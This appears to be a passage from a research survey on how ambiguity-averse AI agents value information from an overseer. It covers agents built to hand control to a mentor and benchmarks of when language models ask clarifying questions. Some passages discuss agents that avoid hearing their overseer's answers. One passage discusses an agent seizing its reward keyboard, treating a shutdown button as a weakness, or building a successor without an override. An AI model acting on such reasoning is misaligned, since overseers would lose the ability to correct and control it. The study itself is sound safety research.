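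Randomising matters because it can substitute for information. Suppose Ellsberg's chooser may bet only on black or only on yellow. Either bet might have no chance of winning. A count of the balls would show which colour is more common, and so guarantee at least a 1/3 chance of winning. But tossing a fair coin to pick the colour also gives a 1/3 chance, so the count doesn't improve the worst case for a chooser who can randomise. Rob doesn't need a coin, because booking regardless of the reply is already a complete hedge.

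If Rob were a Bayesian who thought every value of q from 0.1 to 0.9 equally likely, he would ignore Alice's reply on its own but would give up as much as 1.125 to see the record first. The record would show him how to interpret her reply, and learning q and then hearing the reply would be worth 3.125.

Sadler (2012), in *Minimax and the Value of Information*, traces this complaint to Savage, who objected in 1954 that an agent following the worst-case rule might ignore even "extensive" information. Savage suggested minimising the largest possible *regret* instead, meaning the shortfall from the best result the agent could have achieved. Suppose Alice's reply is free and a regret-minimising Rob can pay to learn q first. If Rob books regardless, it could fall short by as much as 3, because it could have got 5 if Alice's q is 0.1 or 0.9. It would therefore pay up to 3 to learn q. Sadler also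 reports a later suggestion by Parmigiani that the regret rule has the same flaw as the worst-case rule.

One way for a designer to address this while keeping Gamma-maximin is to give Rob a small bonus for asking. If a question only reduces imprecision, the bonus has to cover at most the cost of the question, since it doesn't have to make up for a lost booking.

The other is to choose questions to which every possible answer would be useful. In the last row of the table, Alice either understands the buttons on her phone or has them the wrong way round, and Rob has no idea which. The set of possible values for q is not convex, because the record can't show that q is 0.5. Whichever value the record shows, Rob will know how to read Alice's reply, so it would give up as much as 3 to learn that value.

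The value of a safe answer also depends on whether it removes all of the agent's uncertainty. Suppose Rob's probability that Alice likes the hotel ranges from 0.4 to 0.7. Rob could learn the exact probability from a survey of similar travellers. In the worst case, that probability is below 0.5 and Rob does nothing, as it would have without the survey, so the survey is worth nothing to it. A truthful answer from Alice about whether she likes this hotel is worth at least 4.

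### When the overseer vouches for herself

If there is no record of Alice's past replies, the agent could ask her how reliable she is, but her answer may be as hard to interpret as her opinion of the hotel.

Suppose Rob is 80% sure that Alice understands the buttons and thinks there is a 20% chance that she has them reversed. She is right 90% of the time if she understands them and 10% of the time if she has them reversed, so her overall reliability is 0.74. Asking her about the hotel and doing what she says is worth 3.4, compared with 2 for booking at once, so Rob wants to ask.

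Now suppose Rob first asks Alice whether she understands the buttons, and assumes only that her answer is correct with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. Whichever answer she gives, Rob's probability that she understands them widens from exactly 0.8 to a range of 0.31 to 0.97, and its estimate of her reliability about hotels widens from 0.74 to a range of 0.35 to 0.88. The bottom of this second range is too low for Rob to want her reply about the hotel, so it books without consulting her, which it would not have done without the extra question. Booking this way is worth 2, so asking the extra question leaves Rob 1.4 worse off.

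This is dilation again, now with the extra question. If the top of the range for her answer about the buttons stays at 0.9, the extra question is worth asking only if the bottom is above about 0.71. Rob could try to establish that lower figure by asking another question, but the same difficulty can arise with each new question about how to read the last one.

The regress stops when Rob reaches evidence that it knows how to interpret. The ten test questions described earlier don't rely on Alice's judgement of herself, so they are one example, provided that the members of Rob's committee are themselves unsure how reliable she is.

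### Valuable and weakly valuable information

Galanis (2021), in *Dynamic consistency, valuable information and subjective beliefs*, weakens dynamic consistency in a different way. Galanis asks what preferences an agent must have to welcome all information, whereas Tallon and Vergnaud's result concerns a particular kind.

He illustrates the problem with a version of Ellsberg's urn that holds 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in unknown proportions. As before, learning whether the ball is yellow would lead the agent to swap the bet it likes for one it doesn't, so it would rather not know.

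To generalise this, Galanis splits dynamic consistency into two directions. Both concern two options, f and g, that have the same results unless some event E occurs. The first direction requires an agent that prefers f to g now to still prefer it after learning E. The second requires an agent that would prefer f after learning E to prefer it now. Galanis proves that the second direction holds if and only if information is valuable to the agent, meaning that more detailed news is never worse for it than less detailed news, whatever the options.

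The proof is simple in both directions. If the requirement holds, we can start with the choice the agent would make without information and replace it, one finding at a time, with the choice it would make after that finding. Each replacement is at least as good as what it replaces, so the informed plan is at least as good as the original choice. If the requirement fails for some f and g, we can offer the agent only f and g, plus news of whether E occurred. With the news, it will end up with f although it now prefers g, so it will refuse the news. Rob violates the requirement when E is a yes from Alice. After a yes, it prefers doing nothing to booking, but beforehand it prefers booking whatever she says, which has a worst case of 2, to booking only on a no, which has a worst case of −3.

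The theorem requires convex preferences, meaning that if two options are each at least as good as a third, any mixture of them is too. It also requires a condition that Galanis calls status quo bias. If the agent would prefer f to g after some news, given at least one possible earlier choice, it must also prefer f to g when its earlier choice was f. Rob meets the first condition because a mixture of two options never has a worst case below both of theirs. It meets the second because it ignores its past choices.

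Information can harm an ambiguity-averse agent even when the agent knows how likely each answer is. Galanis gives an example with two possible findings, where every member of the credal set assigns each finding a probability of one half. The same thing can happen to Rob. Suppose Rob puts the probability that Alice likes the hotel at exactly 0.5, and that booking gains 10 if she does and loses 6 if she doesn't. Booking is again worth 2. Whatever q is, the chance that she says yes is exactly 0.5. But after either reply, Rob's belief ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, so booking has a worst case of −4.4 and Rob does nothing. Rob would therefore give up as much as 2 to avoid hearing her answer.

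Galanis then proposes a weaker requirement. An agent may prefer g before learning E and f afterwards, but only if, before learning E, it prefers some mixture of the two to g alone. This is half of what he calls weak dynamic consistency, and the other half concerns how the agent updates the beliefs that its willingness to trade reveals. He proves that an agent that meets this requirement finds information *weakly valuable*, meaning that it likes some mixture of the more informed and less informed outcomes at least as much as the less informed outcome. The converse needs one more condition, "no flat kinks", which excludes agents that prefer g to f but are indifferent to replacing a small share of g with f. A Gamma-maximin agent can be indifferent in this way because it judges options only by their worst case.

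Galanis offers this as a partial answer to Al-Najjar and Weinstein's criticism, because an agent that likes such a mixture at least recognises that the information has some value. For example, suppose Rob's committee has two members who disagree about Alice. One thinks she is choosy and careful, with a 75% chance of liking the hotel and an 85% chance of answering correctly. The other thinks she is easily pleased and answers at random, with a 90% chance of liking the hotel and a 50% chance of answering correctly. If Rob asks, it will book only if she says yes.

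| | Choosy Alice | Easily pleased Alice | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book without asking | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Ask | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Ask with probability 3/5 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |

Rob would give up 1 to avoid asking. But it would rather toss a weighted coin to decide whether to ask than not ask at all, so Alice's answer is weakly valuable to it.

This still falls well short of wanting to ask. If the coin comes up "ask", Rob can ask, with a worst case of 4, or book, with a worst case of 5. A sophisticated Rob will book and knows this in advance, so the coin doesn't help it. Only an agent that follows the coin's result can secure 5.6, and even that agent makes two decisions in five without consulting Alice.

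In the original example, Alice's answer is not even weakly valuable. Rob is certain of 2 if it books and foresees 0 if it asks, so a mixture that gives asking a share a is worth 2(1 − a), which is below 2 whenever a is above zero. The 120-ball urn gives the same result if the agent allows for every possible proportion of red and yellow balls. In both cases the uninformed choice is a complete hedge, with the same value under every member of the committee, so mixing in anything that is worse under some member lowers the worst case. Some agents that refuse information therefore meet the weaker requirement, but the ones in the standard examples do not.

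### Keeping plans about answers but not about coin tosses

Whether an agent obeys its own coin tosses affects how it treats information in general. Bade (2022), in *Dynamic Semi-Consistency*, argues that an ambiguity-averse agent should keep to its plans when it receives evidence, but not when it tosses a coin.

Bade's argument begins with an objection to Ellsberg by the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. If an urn holds only black and yellow balls, someone who may bet on either colour can hedge by tossing a fair coin to choose one, so they need not pay for a bet with known chances. She extends this to a large class of decisions. If an agent keeps to all its plans and can randomise, an agent with exact probabilities might have made the same choices, so an observer could not tell from them that the first agent was averse to ambiguity. For example, Rob's plan to book regardless of what Alice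 says is also the best plan for a Bayesian who thinks her replies are no better than chance.

An agent that keeps to none of its plans has the opposite problem. In Bade's example, which is almost the same as Rob's, the agent would do best to bet on an event with a probability of 3/5. But after either of two ambiguous signals, it may switch to a lottery worth slightly less than an even chance of winning. Bade describes this as learning that works like forgetting, and asks why the agent would pay any attention to the signals.

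Bade therefore treats the two kinds of news differently. When a dynamically semi-consistent agent receives a signal about the world, it carries out the plan that was best beforehand. But the outcome of an independent coin toss doesn't change its preferences. If it disliked both bets before the toss, it still dislikes them afterwards, so it can't use the coin to hedge. Bade shows that an agent that keeps to all its plans and also treats coin tosses as irrelevant to its preferences must be a Bayesian, so an ambiguity-averse agent can't do both.

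A semi-consistent Rob has no reason to avoid Alice's answer. It will carry out its plan to book, so asking and not asking are both worth 2. Resolute choice gave the same result, with the same drawback for an overseer, since Rob books even if she says no. Semi-consistency also only restricts the agent's preferences, without specifying how to produce them. Bade notes that a designer could meet this requirement by letting later preferences depend on the earlier plan, or by requiring consistency only for selected events.

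Semi-consistency does have one advantage for questions that reduce imprecision. Suppose an agent has to bet on whether a ball drawn from an urn is black or yellow. If it can hedge by tossing a coin to choose its bet, a count of the balls won't raise its worst-case chance of winning. A semi-consistent agent can't hedge that way, so the count does help it in the worst case. It will therefore pay for some answers that a fully consistent agent would accept only for free.

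Bade's last example shows how such an agent might treat an overseer whose answers are usually clear. We can restate it as a choice of hotel. Alice is equally likely to prefer the first hotel or the second. Booking the one she prefers is worth 21 and booking the other is worth 0, while a third hotel is worth 10 whatever her preference. If Rob asks, there is a 70% chance that she will name the hotel she prefers. Otherwise she gives a vague reply, after which the probability that she prefers the first hotel could be anywhere from 1/3 to 2/3.

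Without asking, the best Rob can do is 10.5, by picking one of the first two hotels. If Rob asks, it books the hotel Alice names, or the third if her reply is vague, because either of the others then has a worst case of 7. Asking is worth 17.7, so Rob asks even though the answer might make its belief less precise. A Bayesian would also ask, but after a vague reply it would gamble on one of the first two hotels, since under any exact probability at least one of them is worth 10.5 or more. A fully consistent agent with a coin would toss it to choose between those two. Only the semi-consistent agent books the safe third hotel after a vague reply.

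## Learning algorithms that are built to ask a mentor

A designer can also build requests for help into the agent's algorithm, so that asking doesn't depend on how the agent values information. Several researchers have done this in reinforcement learning, where an agent normally learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Trial and error is dangerous if a single mistake can be permanent, so these researchers give the agent a mentor, a person or trusted program that can choose actions for it.

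The agent then usually hands over, meaning that the mentor picks the action and the agent carries it out. It does not ask or defer in the senses used so far.

### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that starts with a large collection of world-models. Each model predicts the agent's observations and rewards after any sequence of actions. The agent gives every model a weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. At each step it takes models in descending order of weight until their total weight exceeds a fixed number β. It then looks for the policy, or way of acting, whose lowest expected reward over these models is highest. This is Gamma-maximin with a credal set that the agent rebuilds at every step.

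For example, suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and Rob has four models of what booking the hotel would be worth.

| World-model | Weight | Book | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.17 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

If β is 0.75, Rob keeps only A and B, and booking has a worst case of 0.8, so Rob would book. If β is 0.95, Rob keeps C as well. Booking then has a worst case of 0.3, so Rob would do nothing.

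Before acting, the agent decides whether to hand over to the mentor. It draws one world-model at random according to the weights, and one model of how the mentor behaves, then works out how much reward the mentor would get if both models were correct. The agent hands over if this reward is higher than its own worst-case value plus a random positive amount. It also hands over whenever its worst-case value is 0, the lowest possible reward.

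Suppose Rob is sure that Alice would book, and the random amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. With β at 0.95, Rob's own worst-case value is 0.5. If Rob draws A, Alice's choice looks better by 0.4, and Rob hands control to her with probability 0.2. If Rob draws B, the probability is 0.15, and if Rob draws C or D, it keeps control. Overall, Rob hands over control 14.5% of the time, compared with 2.5% when β is 0.75, so here pessimism makes Rob turn to its mentor more often.

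But the requests come from a rule that Cohen and Hutter added to Gamma-maximin because pessimism discourages exploration. If Rob also judged Alice's choice by its worst case, handing over would be worth 0.3 and he would never do it. The rule uses the agent's own estimate of how well the mentor would do, but doesn't count the value of what the agent might learn from her.

Rob would also learn less from Alice's choice than in the earlier examples. In Cohen and Hutter's formulas, the mentor's actions change the weights on the models of the mentor, while only observations and rewards change the weights on the world-models. If Alice books the hotel, Rob learns something about how she behaves and, once the reward arrives, about what the booking was worth. It doesn't treat her decision as evidence that the hotel suits her. Her choice therefore can't cause dilation, but Rob also loses the kind of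 evidence that made her answer worth having.

### Why the agent respects precedent

Cohen and Hutter's main safety result is that, with a high enough β, the agent will probably never cause an event that has never happened before. This holds for any event that some program could detect within certain limits on time and memory, even if nobody has described the event in advance or could recognise it when it happens.

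To see why, let E be the event. Among the agent's models is a rival to the true one that makes identical predictions until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. As long as E hasn't happened, the two models have predicted everything equally well, so the ratio of their weights never changes. If β is high enough, the rival stays in the set. Any policy that would cause E right away then has a worst case of 0, so the agent does something else, or hands over if every policy has a worst case of 0. The probability that the agent is never the first to cause E is at least

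1 − (1 − β) / w

where w is the weight that the agent originally gave to the rival model. This can require extreme pessimism. If w is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β to be at least 0.99999999.

The agent nevertheless needs its mentor less and less. Models that predict badly lose weight, and the remaining models' predictions about the results of the agent's own policy become accurate. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor would, under any pair of world-model and mentor-model that remains credible. The mentor's apparent advantage shrinks towards zero, while the random amount added to the agent's own value is always positive, so the probability that the agent hands over to the mentor also approaches zero.

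The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and an action with a reward of 1/2. In the long run, the agent takes the better action more than half the time, for any value of β.

These results are about reward, which may not match what the overseer wants. Cohen and Hutter consider an agent whose operator types in its reward at a keyboard. One model treats the reward as whatever number someone enters, which would make seizing the keyboard worthwhile. Another treats it as a measure of how satisfied the operators are. If the agent keeps both models, it judges seizing the keyboard by the second, under which the operators would presumably be unhappy. Cohen and Hutter offer this only as an informal argument and say that such reassurances need more rigour.

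### Caution with exact probabilities

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a similarly cautious agent that has exact probabilities and maximises expected reward. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts out believing that a large loss, −L, is also possible. After a long run of good rewards, it is wary of trying anything new, because it could gain only a little and believes it might lose a lot.

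The agent hands control to the mentor in two situations. First, an override gives the mentor the next step whenever the agent's expected future reward falls to −1 or below. If L is 99, a 2% chance of losing 99 at every step from now on is enough to trigger it. Second, the agent hands over at random, with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, to learn from what the mentor does. That probability is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000, and later random handovers last slightly longer than earlier ones.

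The random requests and the override are both rules that the designers added, and in both the mentor supplies actions. The random requests become rarer on a fixed schedule, regardless of how much the agent has learned, while the override becomes rarer because the agent grows more confident that the loss won't occur. The expected number of overrides has a fixed limit, however long the agent runs.

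Ebtekar and Cohen prove that over the first T steps, the agent falls noticeably short of its best mentor on only about T^(2/3) of them. Cohen and Hutter's earlier result covers a single mentor and gives no such rate. The new agent also never causes an event before a mentor does, provided that

L ≥ 2^(K + C)

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that can recognise the event, and C is a constant. An event that takes ten more bits to describe therefore requires an L about a thousand times larger. The limit on how often the override is used grows in proportion to L, so protection against more complicated events may mean many more interruptions for the mentor.

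The agent's reward-maximising part plans as if the mentor would never take over. It resembles the myopic Rob, which asks Alice because it doesn't foresee what it will do after she answers. Ebtekar and Cohen compare their agent to one that plans as if its shutdown button didn't work. Such an agent has no reason to protect the button, and may see a working one as a weakness to get rid of. They expect their agent to be more robust, because its own low expectations trigger the override. But it might still build a successor without an override, which the mentor might be unable to stop.

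### Asking when a situation looks unfamiliar

Neither of these agents is practical. Cohen and Hutter's is tractable only for very simple collections of models, and no computer could run Ebtekar and Cohen's exactly. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) describes an agent that uses no world-models and asks for help when its situation is too different from those it already knows how to handle.

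In their model, each action has some chance of avoiding an irreparable mistake, and the agent tries to keep the product of these chances high. The product reflects how small risks accumulate. An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding such a mistake at each step has only a 37% chance of avoiding one over 1,000 steps. The agent never observes these chances, so it can learn about them only by asking the mentor, who shows what she would do.

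Plaut and colleagues assume local generalisation, which means that if the mentor's action is safe in one situation, it is nearly as safe in a similar one. The possible difference in safety grows in proportion to the distance between the situations. They prove that with this assumption alone, in the worst case, an agent must either keep asking at a steady rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could avoid one with certainty. The agent can avoid this choice if the mentor's policy also belongs to a known class that would be simple enough to learn if mistakes were harmless. The agent's extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor, and the share of steps on which it asks, then both approach zero as the number of steps grows.

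*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends this to an agent that must also collect reward in a world where some actions permanently rule out others. An ordinary learning algorithm first proposes an action. The agent then finds the most similar past situation in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that action. If that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks the mentor again and copies the mentor's action. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action, but it still asks at random from time to time and uses the mentor's answers to improve later proposals.

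These random checks come closest to asking in the sense used for Rob, since the agent hears an answer and isn't bound by it. But the answer is still an action, and a distance threshold and a random schedule determine when the agent asks. It never compares the expected value of asking with that of acting alone, and it would follow the same rules however serious a mistake would be in a given case.

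Over T steps, the number of requests grows roughly as

T^((2n + 1) / (2n + 2))

where n is the number of features that describe a situation. The gap between the agent's total reward and the mentor's grows at about the same rate. The table shows what this means for requests over a million steps, leaving out constant factors.

| Features (n) | Share of steps with a request | How much longer the run must be to halve that share |
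|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 16 times |
| 3 | 18% | 256 times |
| 10 | 53% | about 4 million times |

The agent's requests become less frequent over time, but extremely slowly if it has a rich description of its surroundings. This is mainly because the agent learns only from its mentor, so it has to make requests across the whole space of situations. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could considerably reduce the number of requests.

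Vanessa Kosoy, who helped develop infra-Bayesianism, had already studied the problem in a smaller setting. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a Bayesian learner a subroutine that decides which actions to delegate to an adviser. This limits how much reward the learner loses, even in worlds with traps (states it can't escape from), but only for finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions. According to Plaut and colleagues, the agent can approach the highest possible reward even with a mediocre adviser, as long as she takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that their agent comes close to the mentor's performance, but they allow an infinite number of situations.

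### If the mentor makes mistakes

The safety guarantees do not cover the mentor's own mistakes. Under Cohen and Hutter's theorem, the mentor can still cause E, the event that the agent avoids. If she does, the agent may stop avoiding it. The rival model predicted zero reward forever after E, so if rewards continue, the agent discards that model, and the theorem does not rule out the agent causing E again.

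Ebtekar and Cohen's agent can tolerate a few such mistakes if L is larger. By their formula, L must be about 120 times larger to stop the agent from causing any of the first ten occurrences of an event than to stop it from causing the first. If Alice has booked a terrible hotel nine times, an agent with that larger L still won't make the tenth such booking.

A mentor's job is easier when they take over from the agent than when they approve its proposals, because they only have to act safely, not spot the danger in someone else's plan. Cohen and Hutter point out that people may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never take those actions themselves. But handing over to a mentor also limits what the agent can do. Ebtekar and Cohen note that their agent treats good and bad novelty alike, so it may never achieve an outcome that its mentors couldn't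 reach.

Plaut and colleagues allow a mentor who makes poor choices, as long as she always makes the same choice in the same situation. This rules out someone torn between comfort and price who decides differently from one day to the next. If the mentor makes a consistent mistake, the agent may copy it in similar situations. It is also hard to know how such agents would cope with real people. *YRC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for deciding when an agent should give control to an expert, uses simulated experts, who may lack the variability and biases of human ones.

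### If the true world is missing from the models

Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world is among the agent's models and that the mentor's policy is among its models of the mentor. If the true world is missing, the greatest weight may go to models that fit all the observations so far but are wrong about an action nobody has tried. The set may contain no model that predicts the action will turn out badly, so the agent may see no reason to hand over to the mentor. Increasing β wouldn't necessarily help, because it can only add models from the same collection.

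A designer can make the assumption almost harmless by including every world that a program could simulate, but then the agent can't do the necessary calculations. A smaller collection makes the calculations easier but the assumption riskier. The same trade-off applies to Ebtekar and Cohen's agent, since its guarantees also require its prior to give the true world some weight.

Plaut and colleagues avoid this assumption, but their agent has to measure correctly how similar two situations are. They give the example of two spots on an X-ray, one 3 mm across and the other 3.1 mm. If the risk of cancer rises sharply above 3 mm and the agent compares only sizes, it will treat the spots as similar and handle the second as the mentor handled the first, without asking. They reply that a better description would place the two cases far apart. The agent doesn't need to construct that description, but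 it must measure distances in it perfectly. They compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody yet knows how to build.

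## Whether trained systems meet the conditions

The algorithms with proved guarantees turn to a mentor because their designers wrote a rule telling them to. Most AI assistants in use today are learned agents, whose behaviour comes from training rather than a written decision rule. If Rob were one of these, it would probably run on a language model, a neural network trained first to predict text and then to carry out tasks. The results about credal sets would apply to Rob only if its behaviour happened to fit one of the rules.

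### What training selects

Neth assumes only for the sake of argument that AI agents follow decision rules. He notes that nothing in the transformer, the network design behind current language models, obviously corresponds to such a rule. Training adjusts a network until its outputs earn more reward or match the examples better. Very different internal processes can do equally well in training and then produce different behavior in a new situation.

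Suppose Rob's training covers only cases where it is 60% sure that Alice likes the hotel and knows that her answers are right 90% of the time. A Bayesian, a Gamma-maximin agent, and a system with a simple habit of asking before every purchase would all ask her and do what she says, so Rob's behavior in training doesn't show which of the three it is. They behave differently if Rob knows only that her reliability is between 0.1 and 0.9. A Bayesian who thinks all these values equally likely ignores her answer, the sophisticated Gamma-maximin agent avoids it, and the system with the habit still asks and obeys.

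A learned agent may also have no credal set. A language model can write that a probability is "between 40% and 70%" without that range affecting what it does next. Its answers also vary from run to run, which can look like disagreement within a committee but has different effects. Suppose Rob acts each time on a single value of Alice's reliability, drawn at random from 0.1 and 0.9. Under either value, asking is worth 5 and booking at once is worth 2, so Rob always asks. If it draws again after she replies, it obeys her half the time and does the opposite otherwise. If she is in fact right 90% of the time, obeying is worth 5 and doing the opposite is worth −3, for an average of 1, so Rob would have done better to book without asking.

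Updating is also a problem, because exact conditioning is often intractable and a network can at best approximate it. How often a learned agent asks also depends on how asking affected its reward in training. If the answer to a typical question added 1 to the reward and asking subtracted 2, Rob will have learned not to ask. Rob may then stay silent in a rare case where the answer would add 5, whereas an agent that worked out the value of each question would ask.

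### Describing behaviour without looking inside

One can reply that a decision rule may predict what a system does even if nothing inside the system computes it. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, takes this approach. He measures how closely an agent's choices follow expected utility, without assuming any particular internal computation. His model gives each option i a probability of being chosen:

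Pr(i) = exp(α × EU(i)) / Σ exp(α × EU(j))

The sum runs over all the options j. The parameter α measures the agent's sensitivity to expected utility. At α = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as α grows its choices approach strict maximisation. If Rob's only options are asking, with expected utility 5, and booking, with expected utility 2, it asks 50% of the time at α = 0, about 82% at α = 0.5, and almost always at α = 2.

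Helzner tried the method on two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using insurance claims and Ellsberg-style urns. He varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and found a structured effect on α in two of the four combinations of model and task. He could infer much less about beliefs and utilities from the choices, because a change in one can offset a change in the other. If Rob rarely asks, its choices may not show whether it is confident about the hotel or cares little about a bad booking.

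The method does not test for ambiguity aversion, as Helzner says, because it assumes expected utility. Gamma-maximin could replace expected utility in the formula, but it would be harder to fit. Rules like E-admissibility fall outside the framework because they don't give each option a single score. A low α might therefore come from an agent that chooses almost at random or from one that consistently follows another rule.

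The reply is still good for an assessor, who needs to predict what a system will do and can often do so without knowing how it works. But a description that fits the tested cases may fail in others, as the habit of asking does when Alice becomes unreliable.

### A simulation with learned preferences

Benavoli and colleagues come closer to a learned agent by having the robot in their off-switch game learn the human's utility from data. In each of 1,000 simulations, they drew a utility function at random and used it to generate 30 comparisons between pairs of options, with random errors in the human's choices. The robot estimated the utility function from these comparisons and then chose whether to go ahead with a new option, do nothing or defer.

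The researchers compared four ways of making the estimate. One kept only the most probable utility function, which they treat as equivalent to using a neural network with no measure of uncertainty. The other three represented the remaining uncertainty with different degrees of accuracy. The robot with the single estimate never deferred, while robots using the other three methods sometimes did.

The robot with the single estimate behaved as the researchers had earlier proved any robot certain of the utility must. In the simulation, the three methods that represented uncertainty led to fairly similar decisions, although the most accurate one came closest to the best possible choices. That is mildly encouraging for a system that can only approximate Bayesian updating.

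But the simulation doesn't show that a trained network would defer if it represented uncertainty. The robot learned only the utility function, and the researchers programmed it to choose the action with the highest expected payoff. It represented its uncertainty as a single probability distribution, so the simulation didn't test credal sets. The robot also knew the distribution that the utility functions came from and how large the human's errors tended to be. Benavoli and colleagues concede that such shared knowledge of the starting distribution is unlikely in practice. The paper also uses "neural network" to mean a method that gives one best estimate, but developers can train networks to output probabilities too.

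### When language-model agents ask

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed figures on when current agents ask for information. They took tasks that AI agents could at least partly complete with full instructions and deleted one or two pieces of information from each, producing 285 incomplete tasks. The agents could question a simulated user, a language model that had the original instructions and answered only questions about the missing information. The table gives results for two of the three sets of tasks. A task counts as a success if at least one of three runs met all the requirements.

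| Model | Tool-use tasks: runs with a question | Success without and with the user | Coding tasks: runs with a question | Success without and with the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42%, 74% | 81% | 69%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47%, 78% | not reported | not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39%, 71% | 11% | 79%, 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46%, 72% | 12% | 69%, 73% |
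| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44%, 65% | 0% | 73%, 72% |

On the coding tasks, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did equally well without the user. With the user available, GPT-5.2 asked in most runs and gained 22 points, while Gemini 3 Pro seldom asked and gained 4. This suggests that Gemini 3 Pro missed useful answers by not asking. Imprecise beliefs are an unlikely explanation, because the user had the right answers and even a Gamma-maximin agent has no reason to refuse a free answer that it knows to be truthful. It seems more likely that the model failed to notice the gap or that its training had discouraged questions. GPT-5.2 also asked needless questions in 38% of the runs where it asked anything, according to a language model that graded the questions.

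Claude Sonnet 4.5 also responded to how disruptive a question seemed. Across 300 runs on the tool-use tasks, it asked 266 questions when the prompt described the user as waiting to answer, and 124 when it described a busy executive. Its average gain in partial credit fell from 25.6 to 16.7 points. Under any sensible rule, an agent would ask fewer questions when they are more disruptive. But the first prompt also told the model not to guess, and the second told it to interrupt only to prevent a factual failure, so the model may have been following these instructions instead of weighing the disruption.

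Agents don't always use the answers well either. Among runs where the agent asked a question, the grader found that the agent misread an answer in 8% (Gemini 3 Flash) to 30% (GPT-5.2), and failed to use one properly in 7% (Claude Opus 4.5) to 15% (GPT-5.2). If Rob read 30% of Alice's answers as the opposite of what she meant, asking would be worth 2.6 when she is right 90% of the time, compared with 5 if it read them all correctly. Asking would still be better than booking at once, but not by much.

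An agent's behaviour also depends on its harness, the software that assembles the model's context and runs its tools. *AM-Bench* (2026) tests combinations of models and harnesses on incomplete tasks and finds that the same change of harness can improve one model's success while reducing another's. An assessor therefore has to test the whole system that people will use, because results for the model alone may not apply to it.

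### Training a model to ask

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompting alone was not enough to make language models ask well. The models either asked for clarification on every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. The researchers therefore trained a model with two rewards. One reward depends on whether the query really was ambiguous, and teaches the model when to ask. The other teaches it how to ask, by measuring how much the user's reply helps a separate reference model to predict the correct answer:

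log Pr(correct answer | reply) − log Pr(correct answer | no reply)

If a yes from Alice raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.6 to 0.93, the question gets a score of about 0.44. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) scores questions in a similar way, by how far the exchange moves the model's probability towards the user's true goal. Both methods reward questions whose replies point to the truth. Because they use a single probability for each possible answer, they cannot represent a reply that leaves a wide range of probabilities.

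Li and colleagues' first reward also illustrates why frequent questions are weak evidence that a system values information. The model receives this reward for asking when a query is ambiguous, so it can get the reward by learning to recognize ambiguous queries. This may be an advantage for an overseer, since the system will then ask without first working out whether the answer is worth having. But it may not ask about kinds of ambiguity that its training did not cover.

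Asking often is also different from knowing when to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) reports a trained agent that asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly judged whether clarification was needed in 83.95% of all cases, vague or clear. Other methods with similar asking rates differed substantially in how well they judged this. Training can also reduce the number of questions without losing their benefit. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a model trained to ask about software tasks matched GPT-5's success rate of about 37% while asking an average of 3.0 questions per task, compared with GPT-5's 5.1.

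In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) studied an earlier step, noticing that a decision can't yet be made. They replaced the cost of one or both kinds of mistake with an irrelevant sentence of the same length. The model then had to report a probability, name the missing cost and make no decision. Small language models learned to do this, but then made worse decisions when nothing was missing. For five of six models, overall accuracy was best when one trained model detected gaps and another made the decisions.

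### Choices between known and unknown urns

Some language models make choices that look like ambiguity aversion. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, offered small open models a bet on one of two urns. In one version, the first urn held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the second held 50 balls in an unspecified mixture. Drawing red from either paid $30. Most of the models chose the urn with the known mixture nearly every time, far more often than people typically do.

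When the odds were known, Qwen3-4B in its reasoning mode (where it writes out intermediate steps before answering) chose almost exactly by expected value. A model that does this and also avoids unknown odds fits Gamma-maximin fairly well. But Qwen3-8B behaved erratically, and one version of Olmo3-7B chose largely by the order in which the options appeared. Changing Qwen3-4B's internal activations to induce "sadness" made it choose the known urn less often, while a prompt describing sadness made it choose that urn slightly more often.

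The experiment can't establish that these models have imprecise beliefs. A Bayesian who expects fewer than 25 red balls in the unknown urn also picks the known one, and one who expects exactly 25 is indifferent and may pick either. A stronger test would let the model choose which colour to bet on in the unknown urn and raise the prize there to $33. Under any exact probability, the better colour is then worth at least $16.50, compared with $15 for the known urn. An expected-utility maximiser therefore has to switch to the unknown urn, while a Gamma-maximin agent that treats every mixture of balls as possible, and can't hedge by tossing a coin, stays with the known one.

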